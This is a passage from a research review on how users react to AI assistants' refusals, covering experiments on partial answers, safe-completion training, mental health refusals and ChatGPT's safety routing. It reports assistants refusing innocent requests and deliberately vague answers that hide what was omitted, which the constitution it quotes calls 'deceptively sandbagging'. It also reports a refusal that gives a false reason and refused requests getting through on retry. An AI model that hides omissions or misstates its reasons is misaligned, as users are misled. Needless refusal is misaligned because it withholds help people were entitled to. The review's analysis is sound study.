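| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.42 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
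| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Participants preferred full answers to everything else, but they were more satisfied with partial answers than with explained refusals. On all five measures, partial answers lowered ratings by well under half as much as direct refusals did. Explained refusals also rated better than direct ones, which fits the earlier finding that people dislike bare refusals most. But giving a reason mainly made the assistant seem more transparent. It raised transparency by 1.5 points and satisfaction by only about half as much, whereas a partial answer raised satisfaction by 2 points.

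Participants also rated how well each reply matched what they expected the assistant to share. These ratings accounted for 73% of the variation in satisfaction and 61% of the variation in willingness to use the chatbot again. The user's motive accounted for 2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings and almost none in any other rating. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting users' intent.

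The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks. The same person gave both ratings moments apart about the same reply, and someone who is pleased with a reply will tend to rate it high on both. The percentages also overlap, since those for helpfulness add up to more than 100%. The effect of the kind of reply is firmer evidence because the researchers decided who saw which kind.

### Does a bad motive change the reaction?

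Zheng and colleagues also report that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a benign one, but in the paper's own figures, people with a benign motive reacted more negatively.

The problem is their statistical model, which has separate terms for the kind of reply, the motive, the combination of the two, and whether the assistant treated the request correctly. The reply and the motive together already determine whether the treatment was correct, since refusing a malicious request always counts as correct and refusing a benign one never does. The model therefore can't separate these effects, and the figures for the combinations, on which the claim rests, mean little by themselves. The table avoids this problem for satisfaction by adding up all the terms that apply to each case, with a full answer to a benign request as the zero point.

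| | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial answer | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People with a malicious motive minded a direct refusal about 0.7 points less than people with an innocent one, and they were slightly less satisfied with a full answer. That makes sense if participants felt that an assistant should turn down someone planning harm. The two effects almost cancel out when averaged over all the replies, which may be one reason the motive seemed not to matter. The paper includes no test of these differences, so their exact size is uncertain. The preference for partial answers over other refusals holds under both motives.

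All of these results come from role-play, and the researchers could not check whether participants stayed in their roles. Many of the requests were also very mild, such as "How do vaccines work?" or a question about the benefits of a balanced diet. A general answer to such a question is close to a complete one, so partial answers look better here than they would to the dog owner who needs a number.

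### What assistants do, and what their training favours

Zheng and colleagues then looked at how often assistants give partial answers without special instructions. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on their own 45 requests and 440 more that looked harmful. They gave each model every request three times, once alone, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one. They then used GPT-4o to sort the replies into the five kinds.

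The nine models, all since replaced by newer ones, gave partial answers less often than any other kind of refusal. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, while Claude tended to redirect. Most models became stricter when a request showed a malicious motive, but they rarely switched to partial answers. The count of partial answers may be somewhat low, because they contain no sign of refusal and GPT-4o could have misclassified some as full answers.

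The researchers looked for an explanation in reward models, the programs that score an assistant's replies during training. Developers typically build a reward model from people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of reply that score highly. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to "I can't help with that" and 0.3 to a general paragraph on the subject. Over many rounds, the assistant will learn to refuse flatly, even if its users would prefer the paragraph.

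Zheng and colleagues used five public reward models and GPT-4o to score all five kinds of reply. The scorers often ranked partial answers last among the refusals. When the motive was malicious, several of the six ranked direct refusals first, though participants liked these least. The scorers also disagreed with each other. On the harmful-looking requests, two ranked full answers first whatever the motive, while others ranked them much lower.

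The low scores could explain why assistants seldom give partial answers, but only if developers' own reward models, which they mostly keep private, give such answers low scores too. The scores may also be justified, because the partial answers were deliberately vague and rewarding vague answers would train assistants to be vague.

### Do people like partial answers because they don't notice what is missing?

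Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They told GPT-4o not to mention refusing or the limits of the reply, and they call the result "an illusion of compliance". People may therefore have been satisfied because the reply misled them. For example, a dog owner who gets three paragraphs on antihistamines and no dose may conclude that nobody knows a safe dose, while one who reads "I won't give a dose" at least knows to ring the vet.

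The transparency ratings support this objection. Participants rated how open each reply seemed about what it disclosed. Partial answers scored 0.94 points below full answers, while explained refusals, which stated that the assistant was declining and why, scored 1.10 points below full answers. Replies written to hide their limits therefore seemed at least as transparent as replies that stated them, which is hard to explain if participants noticed that information was being held back. Users have also found soft refusals harder to recognise than blunt ones.

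The best defence of partial answers is that participants noticed they were getting less and still preferred them to refusals. They rated partial answers 1.34 points lower than full ones on how far the chatbot had complied with the request, and lower by a similar amount on helpfulness. People also often soften refusals to each other, and Zheng and colleagues cite research on politeness that treats vagueness as a way to protect a relationship. On this view, people like partial answers because some information is better than none and because people dislike being told no.

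The defence is only partly convincing. Users can notice that an answer is thin without noticing that the assistant chose to leave something out. A thin answer looks much the same whether the assistant doesn't know more or is following a rule. If it doesn't know, a better-worded question might help, but if a rule forbids the answer, the user would do better to try another source. Participants also rated the replies straight away and never had to use them, so they had no chance to find out what was missing.

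Comparing partial answers with redirections doesn't answer the question either. Redirections lowered satisfaction about twice as much as partial answers did. But unlike partial answers, redirections both declined openly and moved away from the topic the user had asked about, so either or both could explain the difference.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show people the same partial answer with and without a sentence such as "I've left out the dose, because I'm not allowed to give one for animals". Zheng and colleagues did not test a version with such a sentence. In Pasch's votes, replies with an ethical disclaimer did far better than ethical refusals, which hints that disclosing an omission need not put people off. But those disclaimers didn't necessarily mention an omission.

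### Safe completions

OpenAI has trained assistants to give partial help, and in many replies they make clear that the help is partial. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI first used in GPT-5.

Refusal training, the older method, teaches a model to answer in full if a request looks safe and to refuse if it doesn't. This works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when a question about setting off pyrotechnics was worded like an engineering problem. When the user asked for the same details more bluntly, o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

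Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a full answer for harmless requests, high-level guidance without operational detail for restricted subjects, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives where even partial help would be unsafe. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and gets a reward for good ones. One grader scores how safe the reply is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together:

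*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for a dangerous request show the effect.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance with one risky detail | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Open refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| General guidance, nothing said about the gaps | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

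The model does best by giving as much help as it safely can, because it gets no credit for a dangerous reply, even a useful one, and very little for a safe reply that only refuses.

The last two rows have the same reward because the formula has no separate score for honesty about what is missing. The helpfulness grader encourages disclosure by giving credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". But it also gives credit for fulfilling the request directly, so a model could get the same reward for a smooth general answer that doesn't mention its gaps. In the paper's main example, GPT-5 responds to the pyrotechnics question by openly declining to give detailed instructions, explaining that they could enable harm, and offering safe help, such as a checklist of questions for the manufacturer.

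Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This test was more realistic, but its results are harder to attribute to the safety training because the two models differ in many other ways. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, and a language model graded the responses.

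In the controlled experiment, the version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests. On malicious requests, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, but much of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. Among those to questions about biological risks, 15% could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% for o3.

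Human judgements agreed with the automatic ones. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

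(The remaining comparisons for helpfulness were ties.)

These results make it more plausible that people would accept partial help if they were told its limits. The reviewers used their own judgement of what was safe and helpful, and they preferred a model that often says what it won't do. But they hadn't asked the questions themselves, so a refusal didn't deprive them of help they needed. They were also comparing whole training methods, which differ in how much the model helps as well as in how it declines. Yuan and colleagues didn't separate the replies that disclosed a gap from those that didn't, so their study doesn't test the effect of disclosure either.

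Developers can also design assistants to refuse openly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a technique that keeps the refusal explicit and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Some related methods instead replace the refusal with safe content.

### What developers' own rules require

Two leading developers publish documents on how their assistants should behave, and both bear on whether an assistant may hide that it is holding back.

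Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, rules out giving a partial answer without saying so. If Claude helps with a task, even in part, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Deliberately giving a worse answer while implying it is the best available counts as "deceptively sandbagging". Claude may keep its reasons to itself if it thinks that prudent, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

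Under this rule, Claude could give the dog owner general information about antihistamines and add, "I'm not going to suggest a dose." It could not let the owner think the general information was everything, but it would not have to say why it left out the dose. There is a case for requiring Claude to disclose a refusal but not to explain it, because a precise reason can sometimes reveal the detail that makes a request dangerous, while simply declining seldom does.

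A reply can meet the rule's minimum standard for honesty and still annoy people. "I can't answer that" meets that standard, but it was the least popular reply in Zheng's experiment. The partial answers that participants liked best would break the rule, at least where the assistant could have given a full answer. They would comply if the assistant added one sentence of disclosure.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that quietly leaves out half an answer is hardly being truthful about what it does. Another value,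 human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This supports the same conclusion, because users can't choose to look elsewhere if they don't know that anything is missing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also record that the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August. These principles are broader than Anthropic's passage, which explicitly addresses partial help, so applying them to a particular reply takes more interpretation.

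OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to transparency about the rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But even when a company publishes its rules, a user may not learn which one led to a particular refusal. Neither Anthropic's permission to withhold reasons nor OpenAI's general commitment guarantees an explanation when the user wants one.

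Both documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main authors, acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it. In OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. These scores cover all kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often a model leaves something out without saying so.

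## How do people interpret a refusal and the authority behind it?

People often read a refusal as a message about themselves and about whoever made the rule. One man, aged 66 or over, used a language model for coaching and therapy. He once told it that one drink now made him tired, although a couple had not when he was young. The model replied, "I'm not able to give medical advice. You should speak to a doctor." He had not asked for medical advice. He felt that the model was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

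*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals in conversations about mental health. In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 had used language models for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They then interviewed six of the users about their own experiences, and ten of the professionals about refusals that people had described in the survey. Someone who confides in an assistant about grief or loneliness has more at stake than someone asking for the price of gold, so the reactions in this study are probably stronger than most.

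### What people think a refusal means

Some people take a refusal as blame. One woman, who had begun to confide in ChatGPT after a parent's accidental death, felt shame when it told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. She said many users experience such replies as "shaming and blaming us". The professionals worried most about people who already felt hopeless, who might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can itself harm a person in distress, and cite users who found such refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling".

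Others feel suspected of something when an assistant refuses. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her, "I can't break curses for you." She had no plan to break a curse and found the reply insulting. She attributed the reply to Western assumptions about religion. The man who had mentioned his drinking accepted that developers need safeguards against people who try to trick a model, but he wanted a model clever enough to see that he wasn't trying to trick it.

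He also felt watched, and no longer anonymous, once the model seemed to have turned against him. This wasn't unreasonable, because a refusal on safety grounds shows that some program has classified the message. But he couldn't tell from the refusal, or from anything else in the reply, whether a person had read his message or whether anyone would act on it.

A refusal can also look like a company protecting itself. The woman with the prayer called blunt refusals "corporate" and said that they clearly came from something other than the main system. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) heard similar views when they interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. Many doubted that companies were sincere about safety, and suspected that the restrictions were meant more to protect the companies' image or limit their legal liability than to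 protect users' wellbeing. One user found that pressing "retry" several times often got a refused request through, and concluded that the developers must know how weak their restrictions were. A more innocent explanation is that models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different replies.

Sundar and Nass asked whether people respond to a computer or to its programmers. These interviews suggest that some users do both within one conversation, treating the friendly voice as a companion and the refusal as an interruption by the company. Users have little evidence to check that guess. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe companies' policies on what models may say as opaque and frequently changing, so they built a public system that tracks refusals over time. A stock referral that looks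 like corporate caution may also be required by law. A California law signed in October 2025 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

Developers presumably want users to see a refusal as a sign of care. One man in Tang's study came to see it that way. When ChatGPT refused to continue, he told himself that he was getting too worked up and that it had stopped for a reason, and he began to feel better. But people don't seem to draw this conclusion readily. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, occasional refusals did not make an assistant's other answers seem more accurate. That result only concerns care about facts, though, and a person can think an assistant is careless about facts and still believe it means well.

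### From expectation to aftermath

How a user interprets a refusal depends on more than its wording. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases: the expectations the user brings, the moment that triggers the refusal, its wording, any referral to outside help, and the aftermath. Their participants suggested changes to each phase.

**Expectations** can make a refusal feel like a betrayal. The man who later saw refusals as care had first read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbots and come to think of ChatGPT as a friend. He was furious when it refused to discuss a subject, because he thought a friend should talk about everything. Another user thought of the model as a tool and still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him in an online quarrel. Participants wanted assistants to explain their limits before people confide in them. A clinician said she tells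 all her patients in advance that she must act if she believes they may kill themselves. Another professional suggested something like a medicine label, listing signs that the tool has started to do harm.

Assistants often refuse because they misread the request, as with the drink and the prayer. One therapist described a person who had asked a model where to find methamphetamine. She could see why the model refused, but said a clinician would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug. For example, a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for it. Users wanted the assistant to check what they meant before refusing. Professionals suggested matching the response to the level of risk, as clinicians do when they ask suicidal patients whether they have a plan, have the means to carry it out or have attempted suicide before, and become more concerned with each yes.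 Participants recognised that this would involve trade-offs with privacy and safety.

**The wording** could be hard (a flat "I can't help with that") or soft (a change of subject), and both could feel like a sudden withdrawal of support. The woman who had felt shame at hard refusals still preferred them, because "they're easy to identify" and she knew that something she had written had triggered them. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers. But over time she had learned to spot the stock phrases in replies that seemed to continue the conversation, and those phrases spoiled the voice she had come to rely on. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests a drawback that emerges over time, which Zheng and colleagues could not have measured because they asked people to rate partial answers in a single sitting.

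Participants preferred wording that attributed the limit to the system instead of the user. They also wanted the assistant to stay present after refusing. One idea was a "listening mode", in which the user could keep writing while the assistant stopped responding in its usual voice.

The two groups disagreed about **referrals** to professional help. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, because he obviously knew he could. The woman who preferred hard refusals has a disability, and found suggestions such as taking a walk outside distressing. She was also wary of 988, the American crisis line, because a call can lead to a police visit. The professionals generally supported referrals as the safest option, though one said that giving only a phone number might make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". Both groups wanted referrals that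 fitted the person, such as local services. A therapist suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, because even that choice can restore some sense of control.

People felt differently about the response afterwards. The man who had been furious at his "friend" later decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could follow the advice more easily than most. The user who had felt betrayed accepted that the machine was trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help him. The woman with the prayer tried Gemini instead. A professional observed that when therapists have to break a patient's confidence, they can work to rebuild the relationship afterwards, which an assistant may be unable to do. Participants suggested that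 the assistant should at least follow up, for example by asking whether the person had contacted any of the services it listed.

On this basis, Tang and colleagues recommend that developers design a refusal for its effect on the person, such as making it easier to seek help, rather than treat it merely as the absence of an answer. They also recommend judging a refusal in light of how the system behaved earlier. The same refusal may do little harm if the system has explained its limits and kept some distance, but much more if it has encouraged intimacy.

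### How far the interviews can be trusted

The survey results are milder than the quotations. Respondents rated the psychological effect of refusals in short written scenarios on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Users | 3.64 |
| Professionals | 4.07 |
| Short-term effects, both groups | 3.49 |
| Long-term effects, both groups | 4.07 |

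On average, people expected refusals to be slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral in the long run. But the long-term ratings are predictions about somebody else, and no one followed real users to check them.

The gap between users and professionals is only about a quarter of the typical spread of individual ratings, and Tang and colleagues report no statistical test of it. The groups also rated partly different refusals, because users saw scenarios that matched their own use of AI while professionals saw a random selection. The scenarios weren't typical either. The researchers condensed them into seven from 18 relevant accounts, which they found among 2,791 search results from Reddit and news sites, and they acknowledge that people are more likely to post about bad experiences than good ones.

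Only 13 of the 32 users reported a refusal of their own, and only six gave interviews. All participants were volunteers who lived in the United States. The study is good evidence that people can read a refusal as blame or surveillance, and it explains how they come to do so. It can't show how common these readings are, even among people who use AI for support.

### The moral language of refusals

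Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language chatbots use to refuse "unsafe" requests. The refusals tended to open with an apology and then take a moral position, advising users on what was "important" and "not appropriate". A reader who feels scolded despite the apology may be reacting to this advice.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, measured how often this happens. They started from the linguistic idea of "face", the self-image that people claim in front of others. A refusal threatens the face of the person who asked. People usually soften that threat with apologies, hedges or excuses, and take some of the embarrassment on themselves, whereas criticism adds to the threat.

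Their scheme for classifying a response has three layers:

- The action: whether the assistant complied fully, partly or not at all.
- The reason for not complying: none, a lack of ability, a policy, or ethics (which includes harm and illegality).
- The form: whether the refusal was explicit or implied, and which of 11 features came with it, such as an apology, empathy, criticism of the request or an alternative.

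Li and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 16 models from six developers, counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model. GPT-5.5 classified the 3,200 results. It chose the same reason as two of the researchers for 94% of the refusals in a sample they had classified by hand.

The models refused in 77% of cases. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of these refusals, no reason in 23%, a policy in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and the models never hedged. More than half offered help with something else, and 39% provided some.

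The style has changed quickly. Among three OpenAI models in the study, refusals took these forms:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 92% | 23% | 9% |
| Ethical reason | 8% | 73% | 87% |
| Apology | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| Request described as wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% |
| Offer of other help | 4% | 52% | 85% |

All three models are now out of date. GPT-5.3 usually gave a reason and offered an alternative, which is consistent with the findings of the experiments on bare refusals. But the reason was usually a moral one, and the apology had almost disappeared. Anthropic's models also stopped apologising over this period, although Claude Opus 3 was already using strongly moral language in 2024.

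Li and colleagues interpret ethical reasons as blaming the user, but their category also includes reasons that accuse nobody, such as "That could expose someone's private conversations." The share of refusals that described the request as wrong is a better measure of moralising, and it was still between 55% and 91% for most of the models.

The requests were also harmful by design, and some concerned weapons or the sexual exploitation of children, so criticism may be appropriate. The people in Tang's study were upset because a model had misread an innocent message, and Li's data don't show how models word refusals of innocent messages. The results on suicide and self-harm are more relevant. Models showed the most empathy on these requests, but about 40% of their refusals still described the request as wrong, whereas clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude.

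A kindly worded refusal can also imply an accusation. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional to anyone having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues suggest that a user may hear this as a diagnosis, but they studied only the models' replies, not users' reactions to them.

### One refusal in five wordings

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to get into her late father's email account. The developer doesn't let the assistant explain how to get into other people's accounts, because it cannot check who is asking. The assistant could word its refusal in several ways. The first four examples are invented, and the last is a message that one of Tang's participants quoted.

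| Wording | Reason given | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | None | Unclear, so she has to guess |
| "Getting into someone else's account is illegal and a violation of their privacy." | Ethics | The daughter |
| "My developer's rules don't let me give steps for getting into another person's account." | Policy | The developer |
| "I can't check who has the right to open an account, so I don't give steps for it." | Lack of ability | The assistant |
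| "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." | Lack of ability | The assistant, but the reason is false |

The ethical wording implies that a bereaved daughter may be an intruder. The policy wording avoids that implication and is the only one that identifies who made the decision. But it doesn't explain the rule, and if she already thinks the company only wants to protect itself, it may confirm her view.

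The last wording comes from Replika, a companion app. The woman who preferred hard refusals to soft ones quoted it and said it felt more positive than a hard refusal. But the message is untrue if a rule forbids the answer, and the daughter might come back next month to see whether the assistant has finished learning. A refusal can therefore blame the system instead of the user and still be dishonest.

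"I can't check who has the right to open an account" is the best of the five wordings in this case because it gives the real reason and accuses nobody. It would be even better if the assistant added that many email providers have a procedure for relatives of people who have died. This judgement is based on what users have said in interviews, as neither Li nor Tang compared such wordings in an experiment.

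### The dispute over ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a different model from the one they had chosen. Many reacted as if they had been refused, even though they still got a reply.

Relations between OpenAI and its users were already strained because the company had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, then brought it back after protests. Fortune (2025) reported that users were mourning models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. According to Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI announced on 2 September that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected".

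Later that month, people noticed model switching that the announcement had not prepared them for. One user's investigation, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, reported that messages were going to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the same weekend in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted. He said OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", so that a suitable model could handle them "with extra care". The system worked one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had originally described the system as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

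Users objected that they had to ask which model was active or spot a small label. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a message saying that GPT-5 had replied while the menu still showed GPT-4o. Users also objected that even paying subscribers could not turn the switching off. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* called the menu "basically UI theater". The triggers seemed arbitrary too. Another forum user, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, reported that an imaginary scenario about company politics had set off a switch.

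OpenAI presented the switch as care, but one user Eom and colleagues interviewed experienced it as a penalty. When the tone changed and a blue badge appeared under the reply, the user felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling". A clearer label might have satisfied people who wanted to know which model they were using, but it would not have helped this user, who had seen the label and objected to what it implied and to losing control over a paid service.

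Users may also have misread what was different about the newer models. Many said these models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult conversations and scored 2,100 replies. The three models showed similar empathy but differed in how cautious they were about giving advice and how early they detected a crisis, a trade-off users cannot see. People may have felt the extra caution and taken it for coldness. But the test did not include the safety model, and an empathy score may not capture the familiar manner that people missed.

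The main changes OpenAI announced afterwards were to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) records an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, meant to help it recognise and respond to distress better. On 27 October the company reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standards, but it doesn't address the complaints about notice and choice.

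OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, despite a user campaign to keep it. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts discussed access to the model, changes in its behaviour, and how OpenAI made and managed decisions about it. The people posting don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, but their argument had become about who gets to decide what happens to the model.

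## Do reasons and a chance to appeal make an opaque decision feel fair?

The #keep4o users objected to how OpenAI made its decisions as well as to the decisions themselves. Research on procedural justice suggests that this is a common reaction. People judge a decision partly by its outcome and partly by the process behind it, so they may accept an unwelcome outcome if the process seemed fair.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) sets out two reasons people may value a fair procedure. It may get them a better result by catching mistakes. It may also show that the authority respects them, which would matter even if the result stayed the same. Older experiments with human decision-makers give some support to the second reason. Folger (1977) found that letting people have their say reduced their sense of injustice even when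 the outcome did not improve. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that it helped even when it came too late to affect the decision.

According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, people accept decisions when they experience voice, neutrality, respect and explanations they can understand. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies his work to AI. Leventhal's 1980 criteria for fair procedures include consistency and correctability. The table applies five of these elements to the woman who asked an assistant how to get into her late father's email account.

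| Element | What it requires | The daughter's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | She can give her side | She can type that her father has died, but this may make no difference |
| Neutrality | The decision rests on facts and rules, without bias or self-interest | She can't tell whether the rule protects account holders or the company's reputation |
| Respect | The authority treats her with dignity | A warning that breaking into accounts is illegal treats her as a suspect |
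| Consistency | Like cases get like treatment | Pressing "retry" may produce the answer she has just failed to get |
| Correctability | Someone can reverse a mistake | She can argue with the assistant, but it can't change its developer's rule |

The daughter can object to a chatbot at once and at any length, which gives her more say than most authorities would, but she has much less chance of getting a wrong decision corrected.

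### How much explanation helps?

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested whether people trust an automated decision more when they know more about it. The idea came from a university class where some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. The students felt better when the instructor promised to adjust the grades, but were upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades together.

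The experiment took place in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see one of three messages with their final grade. The students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they had given themselves over 2 points more than they received.

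| What learners saw | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| The grade, described as the one their peers gave | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation, and each peer's grade before adjustment | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system more when they got an explanation, but not when they also saw the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Confusion probably played some part, because learners who saw these grades said they understood the grading less well than those who saw only the explanation. The individual grades may also have given learners something specific to dispute, such as one classmate's very low grade, in which case lower trust might have been a reasonable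 response to better information.

The explanation that worked best told learners that the algorithm corrected for bias, which also gave them a reason to think the system was fair. Kizilcec acknowledges that an explanation may need to give such a reason to help. The study therefore doesn't show that any moderate amount of detail will raise trust. The averages are also imprecise because only 103 people were divided among six groups.

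Learners who got roughly the grade they expected and read the shortest message had the highest trust score in the table. That message was misleading, because it described an adjusted grade as the one their peers had given. People who are content with a result may not look closely at how a system produced it. Someone whose request an assistant has refused is more like the disappointed learners, and has a reason to read the explanation. A sentence explaining the rule's purpose would probably help that person more than a list of safety scores.

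### Removed posts on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site with more than a million communities, each run by volunteer moderators. Some moderators explain why they removed a post, while others remove it without telling the person who wrote it. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 24% agreed that the removal was fair, and 60% disagreed.

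About 40% of users said they had received an explanation. They considered the removal much fairer than the others did, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations (calculated from the reported coefficient of 0.384). They were only slightly more willing to post in the same community again, by about 0.2 standard deviations. An explanation may therefore change people's opinion of a decision much more than their plans.

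Users rated the removal of their posts as fairer when the explanation told them something new. Whether they thought a person or a bot had written it made no detectable difference. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this is because human moderators often paste in standard text, so their explanations read like a bot's. Half of the users who got an explanation thought a bot had written it, which suggests that automated explanations can work about as well as the human ones people usually get.

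Many users who got no explanation invented one. Some whose political posts had disappeared without notice concluded that the moderators were biased, and one complained of being punished for disagreeing with "the mods' personal opinions". Tang's participants also guessed at the motives behind unexplained refusals.

Another 42% of users learned of the removal only when the researchers invited them to the survey. Users who had already noticed the removal considered it fairer. A silent removal resembles an assistant giving a partial answer without saying so. If the comparison holds, users who discover later that an answer was partial may resent it more than those who knew from the start.

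Users considered the removal of their post fairer if they found the community's rules clear, but less fair if they had read the rules before posting. Someone who has tried to comply has more reason to feel wronged, and several users complained that moderators had removed posts that followed every rule. Anthropic and OpenAI could face the same problem when users read the companies' published rules and then get a refusal that doesn't seem to follow from them.

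The survey can't show that explanations caused the better ratings. Moderators may explain removals more often when a post has clearly broken a rule, and users may find those removals fairer even without an explanation. The sample was also 81% male, and more than half were under 25.

### Does a right to appeal help?

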